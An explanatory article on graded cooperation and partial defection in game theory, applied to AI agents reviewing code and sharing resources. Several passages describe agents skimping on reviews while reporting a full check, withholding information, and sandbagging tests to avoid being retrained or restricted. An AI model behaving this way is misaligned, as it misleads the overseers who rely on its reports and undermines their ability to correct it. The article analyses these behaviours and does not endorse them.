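# Graded versus all-or-nothing cooperation and partial defection among AI agents

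## Cooperation as a quantity: the basic ideas

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, usually treats cooperation as a choice between two actions, cooperating and defecting. In practice, cooperation often comes in degrees. A person, firm or AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can do most of its share and leave out the rest. Doing this deliberately is called partial defection.

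Shared software projects give AI agents many opportunities to defect partially. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents, all running the company's model Claude, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) in one shared codebase without active human intervention. Agents also review code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

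Suppose that one of several agents on such a project reviews changes before they enter the shared code. To review a 400-line change thoroughly, it could trace every function the change touches, run the tests, and try unusual inputs that might break the code. Instead, it traces most of the functions, runs the tests, skips the unusual inputs and approves the change. Its written review looks like any other. Usually nothing goes wrong, but when a bug does get through, it affects the whole team, even though only the reviewer saved effort. The agent did perhaps nine-tenths of the job, so neither "cooperated" nor "defected" describes it well.

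### The two-action game

The standard model of such conflicts is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the Rand Corporation in 1950; the mathematician Albert Tucker contributed the story about two prisoners, each tempted to confess and incriminate the other. The model also fits two agents, A and B, that review each other's code. Each can review carefully (cooperate) or approve the code unread (defect). Suppose each agent starts with 1 point, and a careful review takes 1 point from the reviewer and gives the other agent 2. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

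| | B reviews carefully | B approves unread |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews carefully** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A approves unread** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B reviews carefully, A gets 3 by approving without reading and only 2 by reviewing. If B approves without reading, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by reviewing. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had reviewed.

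Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, here 3), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 2), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, only this ranking matters. If T were 2.01 instead of 3, defection would still be the better choice, for the same reason.

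The dilemma also doesn't require selfish players. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the payoffs can stand for whatever goals the players pursue, and players who each pursue their own goals rationally may still all end up worse off. For an AI agent, the payoff might be the objective in its prompt or whatever its training rewarded.

### Repetition, the discount factor and grim trigger

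Agents on a shared project meet more than once, so defecting in one round can lower an agent's payoff in later rounds. How much that loss matters to the agent now depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. A lower δ can represent either a more impatient agent or a lower probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases.

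The harshest simple way to make the future count is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner's first observed defection, then defect for ever after. *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a chapter of university course notes, works out when this rule holds cooperation together, using the payoffs in the table above. Suppose that B follows grim trigger. If A cooperates in every round, it earns

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

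If A defects now, it earns 3 once. B then defects for ever, A's best reply is to defect as well, and A gets 1 in each later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Cooperating earns 20 points against 12 for defecting at δ = 0.9, but roughly 2.9 against 3.4 at δ = 0.3. For any prisoner's dilemma the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so cooperation requires more patience when the one-off gain from defecting is bigger.

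All of this depends on the players not being able to foresee a last round. In a known last round, the players have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They then have no later cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start this reasoning. In theory, agents that work together on one task with a fixed end are in this position.

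Patience makes cooperation possible but not certain. The folk theorems show that when δ is high enough, a stable pattern of play can produce any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than 1. A pattern is stable if neither player gains by departing from it alone. Careful reviews in every round are one such pattern. Another gives each agent 1.5 on average and includes many skimped reviews that neither has reason to give up by itself. Cooperation can therefore be lasting but incomplete even in the two-action theory.

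Grim trigger fits graded cooperation badly because it depends on identifying a "first defection". In the table, an agent either reviewed or did not. If B traced nine in ten functions, A has to decide whether that counts as a defection, and the rule gives no criterion for deciding.

### The public goods game

With more than two agents, the usual model is the public goods game. Each member decides how much to pay into a pot. The pot is multiplied, and everyone receives an equal share regardless of what they paid in. Because members choose an amount, the basic game already allows partial cooperation.

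In a group of four agents, each has 10 hours of computing time, and the multiplier is 2. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each agent gets 20. If one agent instead contributes 8 and keeps 2, the pot of 38 becomes 76 and each agent's share is 19. The agent that held back ends with 19 + 2 = 21, one more than before, while the other three end with 19, one less. The group's total falls by 2. If all four contribute only 8, each ends with 18. If they all contribute nothing, each keeps its 10.

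In general, an agent with endowment E that contributes c receives

E − c + (m/n) × (the sum of all contributions),

where m is the multiplier and n the number of agents. Each hour that an agent pays in costs it 1 and brings back m/n, in the example one half. As long as m is above 1 and below n, paying in is good for the group and bad for the payer. The agent gains half an hour for every hour it keeps, whatever the others do and however much it has kept already. No special point exists at which holding back starts to pay.

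Group size also matters. If the multiplier stays at 2 and the group doubles to eight, an agent gets back only a quarter of each hour it contributes. The straight-line formula probably understates the incentive to defect in some real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Brennan and Brooks that if each addition to a public good is worth less than the one before, the incentive to defect grows with the number of others who cooperate. Code review seems to work this way, since a fourth careful reviewer will find few bugs that the first three missed and so loses little by skimming.

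### Cooperation level and partial defection

The prisoner's dilemma can also allow degrees of cooperation. In *The Trader's Dilemma*, Verhoeff (1992) describes a continuous prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses any number from 0, total defection, to 1, total cooperation. Verhoeff's example is two traders who swap a box of rice for a box of beans. The two-action game allows only a full box or an empty one, but a real trader might bring a box that is nearly full, on the theory that "the other will not notice a few beans less".

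An agent's cooperation level is the fraction it contributes of what it could contribute, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). An agent that contributes 8 of its 10 hours has a cooperation level of 0.8. Because the scale is relative to each agent's ability, a weak reviewer doing all it can is at 1, even if a strong reviewer at 0.5 finds more bugs.

Some contributions, such as hours, are easy to count, but for others somebody has to choose a measure. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which studies simulated games that last a thousand small moves. In one game, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. No single move amounts to defection, so the researchers treat cooperativeness as a property of an agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes,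 and measure it by how often the agent fires. To reduce the game to a two-action choice between cooperating and defecting, they set two cut-offs. A policy below the lower one counts as cooperating, a policy above the upper one counts as defecting, and anything in between gets no label.

A cooperation level can also differ from partner to partner. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives every agent a separate number between 0 and 1 for each of the others, so an agent might be at 1 towards one colleague and 0.6 towards another. Such numbers may only provide a ranking. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built intermediate policies by blending a cooperative policy and a defecting one in different proportions, and they warn that the resulting degrees only rank the policies. A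 policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but the numbers don't show that it is twice as cooperative. A statement such as "this agent held back 10%" makes sense for hours, money or data, but is shorthand when applied to the quality of a review.

An agent partially defects when it deliberately contributes less than it agreed to, or less than its partners expect, but more than nothing. The cooperation level compares a contribution with the agent's capacity, while partial defection compares it with an agreement or expectation. An agent that promises 0.7 of its computing time and delivers 0.7 has therefore not defected, while one that promises all of its time and delivers 0.95 has defected slightly, even though it contributes a larger share.

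The definition does not require the agent to gain anything. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes cooperation as a willingness to accept personal losses for the benefit of a group, which fits the games above. But an agent can also withhold help that it could have given without losing anything, and this leaves its partners just as short of what they needed.

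For AI agents, "deliberately" should mean only that the agent could have given more in the same situation and that its policy led it to give less. Partners and overseers can mostly leave open whether anything like a conscious intention lies behind this.

### Three things that look the same from outside

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) counted 51 times that a second model reviewed a change Claude had already passed. In 29 of those reviews, the second model found a serious bug. These counts don't show why the first review fell short. Claude may have held back, but there are at least three innocent explanations, and partial defection looks the same from the outside as all of them.

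One possible explanation is lack of ability, where the reviewer did its best but could not catch the bug. Researchers can test this by changing what the task demands and seeing whether the shortfall goes away. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) does this with a group of ten agents, each of which needs pieces of information that others hold. Agents lose nothing by sharing, and all are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. In one version, software sends out all the requests automatically, so an agent's contribution to the others depends on whether it answers them. Shortfalls then suggest that agents are withholding or delaying information. In another version, the software answers every request truthfully, so any remaining shortfall comes from agents failing to ask for the right things or to finish the work. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*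 (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that trade under contracts. Some terms are so strict that an agent will break them despite its best efforts. If breaches persist as the terms become easier to meet, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

Random error can also make cooperation look partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes errors of execution, where a player means to cooperate but something goes wrong, from errors of perception, where the player cooperates but the partner misreads it. For example, a reviewing agent's test run might crash halfway through, or a colleague might look at an incomplete log and conclude that no tests ran. A single error like this is indistinguishable from a small defection. Over many rounds it should be possible to tell them apart, because accidents should not cluster where the agent saves the most effort or where nobody is looking.

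Partial defection is hardest to tell apart from a legitimate decision to economise on effort. Full effort on everything is wasteful, and sensible teams do not want it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, having achieved high coverage and deep reviews, began to look for the least human review time that would not raise the number of incidents or of changes the team had to undo. Under such a policy, a reviewer who skims a low-risk change for two minutes is doing what the team asked, but one who does the same and reports a full check is partially defecting. The difference depends on what was agreed and whether the reviewer is open about what it skipped. If the instructions are vague ("review this efficiently"), there may be no fact about whether the reviewer defected until somebody spells out what they expected.

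### Forms in AI agents, and what each one requires

AI agents partially defect in three main ways: reducing their effort, withholding part of a shared resource or of their information, and scoring below their capability. These differ in how much foresight they require.

A model can put in slightly less effort, as the code reviewer did, without planning to or considering the future. For example, a training process might reward reviews that human graders approve of and penalize computing time. Graders seldom notice that an input went untested, so a review that skips the test and uses less computing time scores higher, and training strengthens the habit of writing such reviews. People in groups also ease off without planning to, which psychologists call social loafing.

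A prompt alone can lead an agent to withhold resources or information. An agent whose operator tells it to maximise its own output has a reason to hoard computing time. Information is slightly different because the sender still has it after sharing it. In the set-up of Yadav and colleagues, an agent earns the same revenue whether it sends a piece of information or keeps it, so its only reason to send is the instruction to help the group. An agent that follows such instructions loosely will share too little, even if it has no plan to withhold. Withholding can also be strategic, as when an agent keeps data to bargain with later. This requires the agent to look ahead, though perhaps only to the end of the task.

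Sandbagging, or scoring below capability, covers a wider range of cases. A prompt can tell a model to answer badly, and training can teach it to fail at selected subjects. Neither requires the model to have aims of its own. But a model could also, without being asked, do worse on only those tests whose results could lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. To do this for its own reasons, the model has to recognise the test, foresee the effects of a high score, and care about something beyond the test. Of the three forms, only this version of sandbagging clearly depends on a long-term goal.

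Observation alone may not show whether an agent weighs the stakes or follows a fixed rule. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) asks whether language-model agents adjust their cooperation to the strategic situation or fall back on fixed defaults, and notes that both kinds of agent can play the same way when every member of a group is a copy of one model. The remedy depends on which kind it is, because grim trigger and its milder variants work by threatening future payoffs, which deters only an agent whose choices today depend on those payoffs. An agent that skims out of trained habit acts as if its discount factor were zero. Its partners can stop cooperating with it, but someone will have to change its prompt or its training to get better reviews.

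## Why giving slightly less can pay: the payoffs of the continuous prisoner's dilemma

An agent that weighs its future payoffs will hold back a tenth of its effort only if it gains more from the effort saved than it loses later as a result. The two-action table has no entry for nine-tenths of a review, so explaining small cuts first requires a rule that gives a payoff for every pair of cooperation levels. One of the two standard rules takes the four payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and fills in the values between them. The other starts from how much the giver loses by helping and how much the receiver gains.

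### Filling in between the four payoffs

Verhoeff fills in the values by linear interpolation, that is, along straight lines. If A cooperates at level a and B at level b, A receives

abR + a(1 − b)S + (1 − a)bT + (1 − a)(1 − b)P.

When both levels are 0 or 1, three of the four terms are zero and the formula gives the payoffs in the original table. With Verhoeff's values of 5 for T, 3 for R, 1 for P and 0 for S, two full cooperators get 3 each. If A drops to 0.9, A gets 3.2 and B gets 2.7. If A drops to 0, A gets 5 and B gets 0. Lowering cooperation by a tenth therefore gives A a tenth of the gain from full defection and does B a tenth of the damage. Sreenivas and Rao (2019), in *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents*, use the same formula and values for simulated agents that set their cooperation level according to their opinion of each partner.

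A gains b(T − R) + (1 − b)(P − S) for each unit of cooperation it withholds. Both differences are positive in any prisoner's dilemma, so A does best at level 0 whatever B does. Their combined payoff is highest when both choose 1, provided that 2R > S + T. A's payoff exceeds B's by (b − a)(T − S), so whoever gives less always ends up ahead, if only slightly.

Using straight lines means assuming that each equal increase in cooperation adds the same value. Verhoeff notes that the formula is related to the average payoff of players who cooperate fully with probability a and b and otherwise defect. A review at level 0.9 is thus worth the same as a full review nine times out of ten and no review the tenth time. This is probably wrong for a lot of work, since the first hour of a review finds more bugs than the last.

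### Costs and benefits

The second construction can represent this. Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton used it in 1999, and Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, set it out in a review of the field. Each player chooses an investment I, which costs the giver C(I) and benefits the partner B(I). An agent that invests x while its partner invests y receives

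B(y) − C(x).

The agent's own investment appears only in the cost term, so in a single round its best choice is to invest nothing, whatever its partner does. Doebeli and Hauert likewise conclude that in evolving populations, where strategies with higher payoffs spread, investment falls to zero unless something else, such as repetition, supports it.

If cost and benefit are both proportional to the investment, this is a special case of Verhoeff's formula. The code-review table is an example, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 for a full review.

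The conclusion changes if an agent also benefits from its own help, for instance because it will build on the code it reviews. Doebeli and Hauert call this the continuous snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift, each of whom would rather shovel alone than not get home. The payoff becomes B(x + y) − C(x), and the outcome depends on the shapes of B and C. Investment can fall to zero, rise to the maximum, or settle in between, or the population can split into high and low investors. With B(I) = 6I − I² and C(I) = I², for example, each agent settles on an investment of 1 even in a single round, although both would do better at 1.2.

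### Small cuts and large cuts

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same two functions show why a small cut in help can be both tempting and nearly harmless. Each extra unit of help benefits the receiver less than the one before and has a higher cost to the giver. The pair does best where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, B′(I) = C′(I). This gives 6 − 2I = 2I, so I = 1.5. Each agent then receives a benefit of 6.75 at a cost of 2.25, for a joint surplus of 9.

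Either agent could invest more than 1.5, but it would lose more from the extra than its partner gained. Two agents that wanted the best joint result would therefore agree to invest 1.5 each. The table shows the effect of one agent investing less while its partner keeps to the agreement.

| Size of cut | Agent saves | Partner loses | Joint loss | Share of joint surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
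| 1% | 0.0448 | 0.0452 | 0.00045 | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.4275 | 0.4725 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.6875 | 2.8125 | 1.125 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 2.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 50% |

Cutting investment by 10% from 1.5 mostly moves value from the partner to the agent. The partner loses 0.4725 and the agent gains 0.4275, so their joint surplus falls by only 0.045. The cost and benefit curves have nearly the same slope near 1.5, so the agent's saving almost equals the partner's loss, and the small difference comes from the curvature. If the agent invests 1.5 − d, the joint surplus falls by exactly 2d², so a cut five times as large destroys 25 times as much surplus.

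The agent's saving follows a different pattern, because cutting the last bit of effort saves the most. Compared with investing nothing, cutting investment by 10% gives the agent 19% of the saving and does 1% of the joint damage. Someone who tracks only the pair's total result would see it fall by half a percent, while the partner would see a 7% drop in the value of the help it receives.

Small cuts are still defections. If both agents cut 10%, each ends with 4.455 instead of 4.5, so both would have done better by keeping to the agreement. A small cut has little effect on the pair's total payoff only when it starts near the optimum. If both agents are already down to investing 1 and one of them cuts another 10%, it gains 0.19 and its partner loses 0.41. In the public goods game, where payoffs are linear, the group loses twice what the agent gains, however small the cut.

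### When the last unit decides

These examples all assume that slightly less work gives a slightly worse result. In some tasks, a small shortfall can make the whole result fail. A proof with one gap does not establish its theorem, and a program with one missing file may not build. Economists call this kind of good a step-level good. In the laboratory game in *Provision of step‐level public goods with continuous contribution*, five people each chose how much to contribute, and all five received the same reward if and only if the total reached a set threshold.

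Suppose that the four agents of the public goods game, each with 10 hours of computing time, now work on a project that either succeeds, which is worth 20 hours to each of them, or fails and is worth nothing. If success takes all 40 hours, an agent that expects the others to contribute in full has no reason to hold back, because keeping one hour would leave it with 1 instead of 20. If success takes only 36 hours, a single agent can keep 4 hours and end with 24 without reducing anyone else's payoff, while keeping a fifth hour would make the project fail. But if each agent keeps 2 hours because there seems to be slack, the total is 32, the project fails, and each ends with 2.

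Agents will rarely know exactly where the threshold is. According to *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, the value of contributing one more unit then depends on how much the good is worth and on the probability that the unit is pivotal, meaning that it turns failure into success. An agent in the example gains 1 by keeping an hour and loses 20 if that hour was pivotal, so keeping it is better when the probability is below one in twenty. If the project is equally likely to need any number of hours from 31 to 40, the fortieth hour has a one in ten chance of being pivotal, and the agent should contribute it. If the range is 1 to 40 hours, the chance is one in forty, and the agent does better to keep the hour.

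In that last case, each hour brings its contributor half an hour on average, as in the ordinary public goods game, because uncertainty makes the average payoff rise steadily with contributions instead of jumping at one point. On any one project, though, a small cut usually does no damage but occasionally makes the whole project fail. The reviewer that skips unusual inputs is often in this position, so a long run of successful projects is weak evidence that its cuts are harmless.

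### How much patience partial cooperation needs

Two agents that are too impatient to cooperate fully in a repeated game may still be able to cooperate halfway, depending on the payoffs.

Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, work this out for Verhoeff's kind of payoffs. They rescale them so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. A player that defects alone gets 1 + g, where g is its gain over mutual cooperation, and a player that cooperates alone gets −l, where l is its loss compared with mutual defection. If both players cooperate at a common level s, each receives

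s(1 + (g − l)(1 − s)).

A player that drops to zero while its partner stays at s receives s(1 + g) once. Under grim trigger it then gets 0 for ever. The condition from the two-action game, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), still applies with these payoffs in place of T and R and with P equal to 0. The s outside the brackets cancels, which leaves

δ ≥ (l + s(g − l))/(1 + g).

The top of the fraction is what a player saves for each unit of cooperation it withholds from a partner at level s. It equals g against a full cooperator, l against a full defector, and a mixture of the two in between. The bottom is what each unit of the partner's cooperation is worth to a player that gives nothing back. Partial cooperation is easier to sustain than full cooperation when g is larger than l, harder when l is larger, and equally hard when they are the same. Martinez-Martinez and Normann compare one game of each kind:

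| Game | g | l | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Lowest δ for s = 0.5 | Payoff to each at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Offensive | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Defensive | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.25 |

The code-review table is the neutral game. In the offensive game, a player gains most by defecting when its partner cooperates. For example, a reviewer can safely skim when its colleague is thorough. If the colleague does less, the reviewer gains less by skimming, which stabilizes cooperation at an intermediate level. With δ = 0.6, players cannot sustain full cooperation, but they can sustain a level of 0.8, which gives each 96% of the full payoff.

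In the defensive game, the main danger is being the only one who cooperates. A careful reviewer on a careless team might have to repair everyone else's changes before it can check its own. When both players hold back a little, each is partly in that position, so each has more incentive to stop cooperating altogether.

Verhoeff gives an extreme example of this kind, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 2¾ and S = 0. Two players who both cooperate at level one-third get 2⅔ each, less than the 2¾ they would get if neither cooperated. On the rescaled payoffs, g = 8 and l = 11, and the formula gives a required discount factor of 1 or more for every level up to two-thirds. No amount of patience can therefore sustain cooperation at those levels, although a δ of 8/9 is enough for full cooperation.

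The formula gives only the levels of cooperation that players could sustain. In Martinez-Martinez and Normann's laboratory test, people who could choose intermediate levels cooperated much less than people who had only two actions.

For the investment game, the same reasoning gives δ ≥ C(I)/B(I), which is I/(6 − I) with the functions used above. The agents need a discount factor of at least one-third to sustain the optimum of 1.5, but only one-seventh to sustain half of it. If δ is 0.3, slightly too low for the optimum, they can still sustain an investment of about 1.38 and keep 99.4% of the surplus. Economists analyze cartels, groups of firms that restrict output to keep prices high, in the same way. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels, first finds the discount factors at which firms can sustain the monopoly price, and then the best output they can sustain at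 any given discount factor.

### When a small cut brings only a small punishment

Grim trigger punishes every observed cut equally, so an agent that defects may as well give nothing. A small cut becomes the better choice when the response to it is also small. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that small responses could stabilise cooperation, because a threat of mild retaliation is easier to believe. Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018) argue in *Escalating games* that small responses can also undermine cooperation.

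In an example from Dubovik and Parakhonyak, mutual cooperation gives each player 0, defecting alone gives 2, and mutual defection gives each player −3. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least 2/5. They then add a milder defection, which gives a player 1 if the other cooperates and gives both players −1 if both use it. If the partner can respond with nothing harsher than mild defection, a player who defects mildly gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2. When δ is between 2/5 and 1/2, cooperation that was stable with two actions therefore breaks down once the third is available. It breaks down completely because, by the same arithmetic, each player then gains from moving from mild to full defection.

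They also prove that for any prisoner's dilemma and any discount factor δ below 1, it is possible to add intermediate levels that leave full conflict as the only stable outcome under such limited punishment. The proof relies on specially chosen payoffs. In one version, a player who moves one-thousandth of the way to full defection gains one-hundredth of the full temptation, but a matching response takes away only one-thousandth of the full loss. Each further step down is as tempting as the first. If the payoffs at the added levels lie on straight lines between the original payoffs, the critical discount factor does not change. The theorem therefore shows that intermediate levels can undermine cooperation, but how often real tasks have payoffs that produce this result is an open question.

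The investment game falls between these cases. Suppose that the discount factor δ is 0.9 and that a partner responds to any cut by permanently lowering its own investment to the same level. An agent that cuts 10% from the optimum gains 0.4275 at once. Each agent then earns 0.045 less in every later round, a total discounted loss of 0.405, so the cut leaves the agent better off. Its best cut is about 5%, to an investment of 1.42. After that, the agent gains nothing by cutting further, because each further cut would reduce the pair's payoffs by more than the last.

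How much a punishment deters depends on how it compares with the defector's gain, and the size of the cut can be a poor guide to that. Dubovik and Parakhonyak point out that their result would fail if players could make the punishment proportional to the gain. An agent gains 0.4275 from a single 10% cut, so its partner has to take away at least 0.475 in the next round to cancel the gain. A one-round 10% cut by the partner takes away only 0.4725.

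## How to answer a partner who gives slightly less

When an agent short-changes its partner by giving slightly less than the partner gave, the partner can ignore the shortfall, withdraw all its help, or reduce its own contribution. Most research on graded cooperation is about how large that reduction should be, and rules that look almost identical can lead to full cooperation or to none.

### Exact matching

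The simplest graded reply is to return exactly what the partner last gave. This extends tit-for-tat, which in two-action games means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. An exact matcher that receives 95 units instead of 100 gives 95 next time.

With the code-review payoffs, where each unit of help takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 2, the partner that gives less saves 5 points now and loses 10 in the next round. It gains overall only if its discount factor is below 1/2, the same limit as under grim trigger. In the investment game, even a patient partner gives slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives 1.42, as worked out above, instead of 1.5.

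Cooperation declines much further if both agents return slightly less than they receive. Suppose two agents take turns and each returns 95% of what it last received. If the first gift is 100 units, the first reply is 95 and the second is 90.25. After 20 replies the level is 100 × 0.95²⁰, or about 36 units, and after 50 replies it is about 8.

If only one agent gives slightly less than it received and the other matches exactly, the level falls with every second reply, to about 60 after 20 replies and 36 after 40. An exact matcher slows the decline but can't stop it, because it never gives more than it received. For the same reason, two exact matchers that start at 60 stay at 60, even if both would prefer 100.

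### Adding a gift

An agent can stop the decline by adding a fixed gift to each reply. If both agents return 95% of what they received plus 5 units, a level of 100 reproduces itself, since 95 + 5 = 100. In general, two agents that each return a fraction s and add a gift g come to rest at

g/(1 − s).

With s = 0.95, the resting point is 40 for a gift of 2 and 20 for a gift of 1. Agents that start below the resting point also move toward it. With a gift of 5, they climb from 40 to about 78 in 20 replies.

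When both agents return 95% and only one adds the 5 units, that agent settles at giving about 51 and the other at about 49. If the generous agent matches exactly and adds 5, it ends up giving 100 and receiving 95. Cooperation stays high, but the short-changer gains 5 units over its partner every round. Against a partner that undercuts by a fixed amount instead of a percentage, the added amount must be at least as large as the undercut to keep cooperation from declining. If one agent adds 5 to what it received and its partner always gives 6 less, both eventually give nothing.

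Biologists call rules of this form, a straight line plus an opening offer, linear reactive strategies. In *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wahl and Nowak (1999) looked for those that can keep defectors from spreading through a population when players make errors. The successful cooperative strategies open with a high offer, then always offer more than the partner did in the previous round, but offer full cooperation only if the partner does. On a scale that ends at 100, "95% plus 5" fits this description if the agent opens high. It answers 90 with 90.5 and offers 100 only in response to 100. Wahl and Nowak also derive a necessary condition for cooperation to emerge, b(1 − p) > c, where b is the benefit of cooperation, c its cost and p the probability of an error. With the code-review payoffs, errors must therefore affect fewer than half of all moves.

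An agent following "95% plus 5" returns 95% of its partner's shortfall. The percentage it returns determines how the two share the resulting loss. Suppose a reviewer returns 80% and its partner works at 0.9 instead of 1, so the reviewer drops to 0.92. The reviewer loses 0.2 in benefit and saves 0.08 in effort, a net loss of 0.12. The partner saves 0.1 in effort and loses 0.16 in benefit, a net loss of 0.06. Over a long interaction, the partner loses half as much as the reviewer, however it varies its cuts. McAvoy and Hauert proved a general version of this in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, showing that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two payoffs even when the opponent has infinitely many donation levels to choose from. If the reviewer returned only half of the shortfall, the partner would lose nothing by cutting, and if it returned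 less than half, the partner would gain.

### Why the slope matters

The slope of an agent's response rule is the share of a change in its partner's cooperation that the agent returns. *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy* (André and Day, 2007) shows that this slope determines whether two players settle at a stable level of cooperation and how high a level they can sustain.

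Two agents with the same rule can stay at any level that the rule answers with itself. Small disturbances die out if the rule's slope at that level is between 0 and 1, and grow if it is above 1. If both agents answer 50 with 50 but magnify every deviation from 50 by 5%, a slip to 49 takes them to zero in about 80 replies, and a slip to 51 takes them to the maximum of 100. An agent that answers each shortfall with a slightly larger one, to discourage further shortfalls, can therefore destroy cooperation after a small accident if its partner does the same. When the agents use different rules, small disturbances die out if the product of their slopes is below 1, so an agent with a slope of 1.2 can still settle with one whose slope is 0.8.

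The slope also sets the price of short-changing. A partner that gives one unit less saves its marginal cost C′ and loses the slope λ times the marginal benefit B′. It has no reason to move in either direction when

λB′ = C′.

For the investment game, with B(I) = 6I − I² and C(I) = I², this gives a level of 3λ/(1 + λ).

| Slope λ | Investment that players can defend | Payoff to each | Share of best joint result |
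|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.88 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 4.44 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 100% |

An agent can overlook a fifth of every shortfall and lose only about 1% of the surplus, assuming a long interaction and no discounting. A partner with a discount factor of 0.9 reacts to a slope of 1 as a fully patient partner would react to a slope of 0.9, which is why the partner in the example above cut its investment to 1.42.

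Adding a fixed gift to each reply does not make up for a slope that is too shallow. Two agents with a slope of 0.5 could each add 0.75 to their replies, so that once both invest the optimum of 1.5, they continue to do so. But one of them could lower its investment to 0.9 and still receive 1.2. Its payoff would rise from 4.5 to 4.95, and its partner's would fall to 3.15.

In an evolving population, each row of the table is evolutionarily stable in the usual sense, meaning that a sufficiently rare variant does no better than the existing type. André and Day argue that only the last row persists. In the other rows, a slightly different variant loses almost nothing against the existing type, and some variants gain noticeably when they meet each other, so they can spread from a very small share of the population. In the last row, where the slope is 1, the pair is already at its joint optimum,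 so such variants have nothing to gain. The simplest strategy of this kind opens with the optimal investment and then matches its partner exactly.

The supporting simulations call for some caution because André and Day introduced the exact matcher by hand, as 1% of all new variants. It took over once it appeared. It did not take over in earlier simulations by Wahl and Nowak, which André and Day attribute to the tiny chance that random mutation produces a slope of exactly 1. That low chance matters less for AI agents, since a developer can program the rule directly. A more serious limitation is that the model covers only partners that interact long enough to reach a stable level of cooperation, and many tasks for AI agents may end sooner.

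### Errors, slow adjustment and the limits of generosity

With a slope of exactly 1, each agent matches the other's last gift, so the two do not return to the optimum after a mistake. If both give 100 and one misreads a gift as 90, it gives 90 in the next round. Its partner copies that in the following round, and from then on each alternates between 90 and 100, for an average of 95.

André and Day show that agents can reduce this problem by adjusting slowly. An agent moves its contribution a fraction γ of the way towards its partner's:

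next contribution = own last contribution + γ × (partner's last contribution − own last contribution).

With γ = 1, this is exact matching. With γ = 0.2, the agent that saw 90 drops only to 98, and the pair settles at 99. Repeated errors still add up. If one agent misreads the other by typically 5 units every round, the pair's average typically drifts by 25 units over 100 rounds with γ = 1 and by 5 units with γ = 0.2, ignoring any upper limit on contributions. The agent that adjusts more slowly does better because it knows its own past contributions more reliably than its partner's, and its own reflect how the partner behaved earlier.

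The disadvantage of adjusting slowly is that a partner who gives less waits longer for the consequences. In the investment game, a partner with a discount factor of 0.9 invests 1.42 against an exact matcher. Against an agent that adjusts slowly (γ = 0.2), it does best by investing about 1.17, because most of the response comes in later rounds, which the partner discounts more heavily. The slow adjuster's investment eventually falls to the same level. The theory of punishment under noisy monitoring addresses the separate problem of deciding whether a low reading is an error.

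In *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2007), Le and Boyd found that generosity helps because it raises contributions to the most efficient level, which exact matchers cannot do once they have started too low. In their model, a generous strategy achieves the highest possible payoff against its own type with or without noise, so its advantage does not depend on correcting errors.

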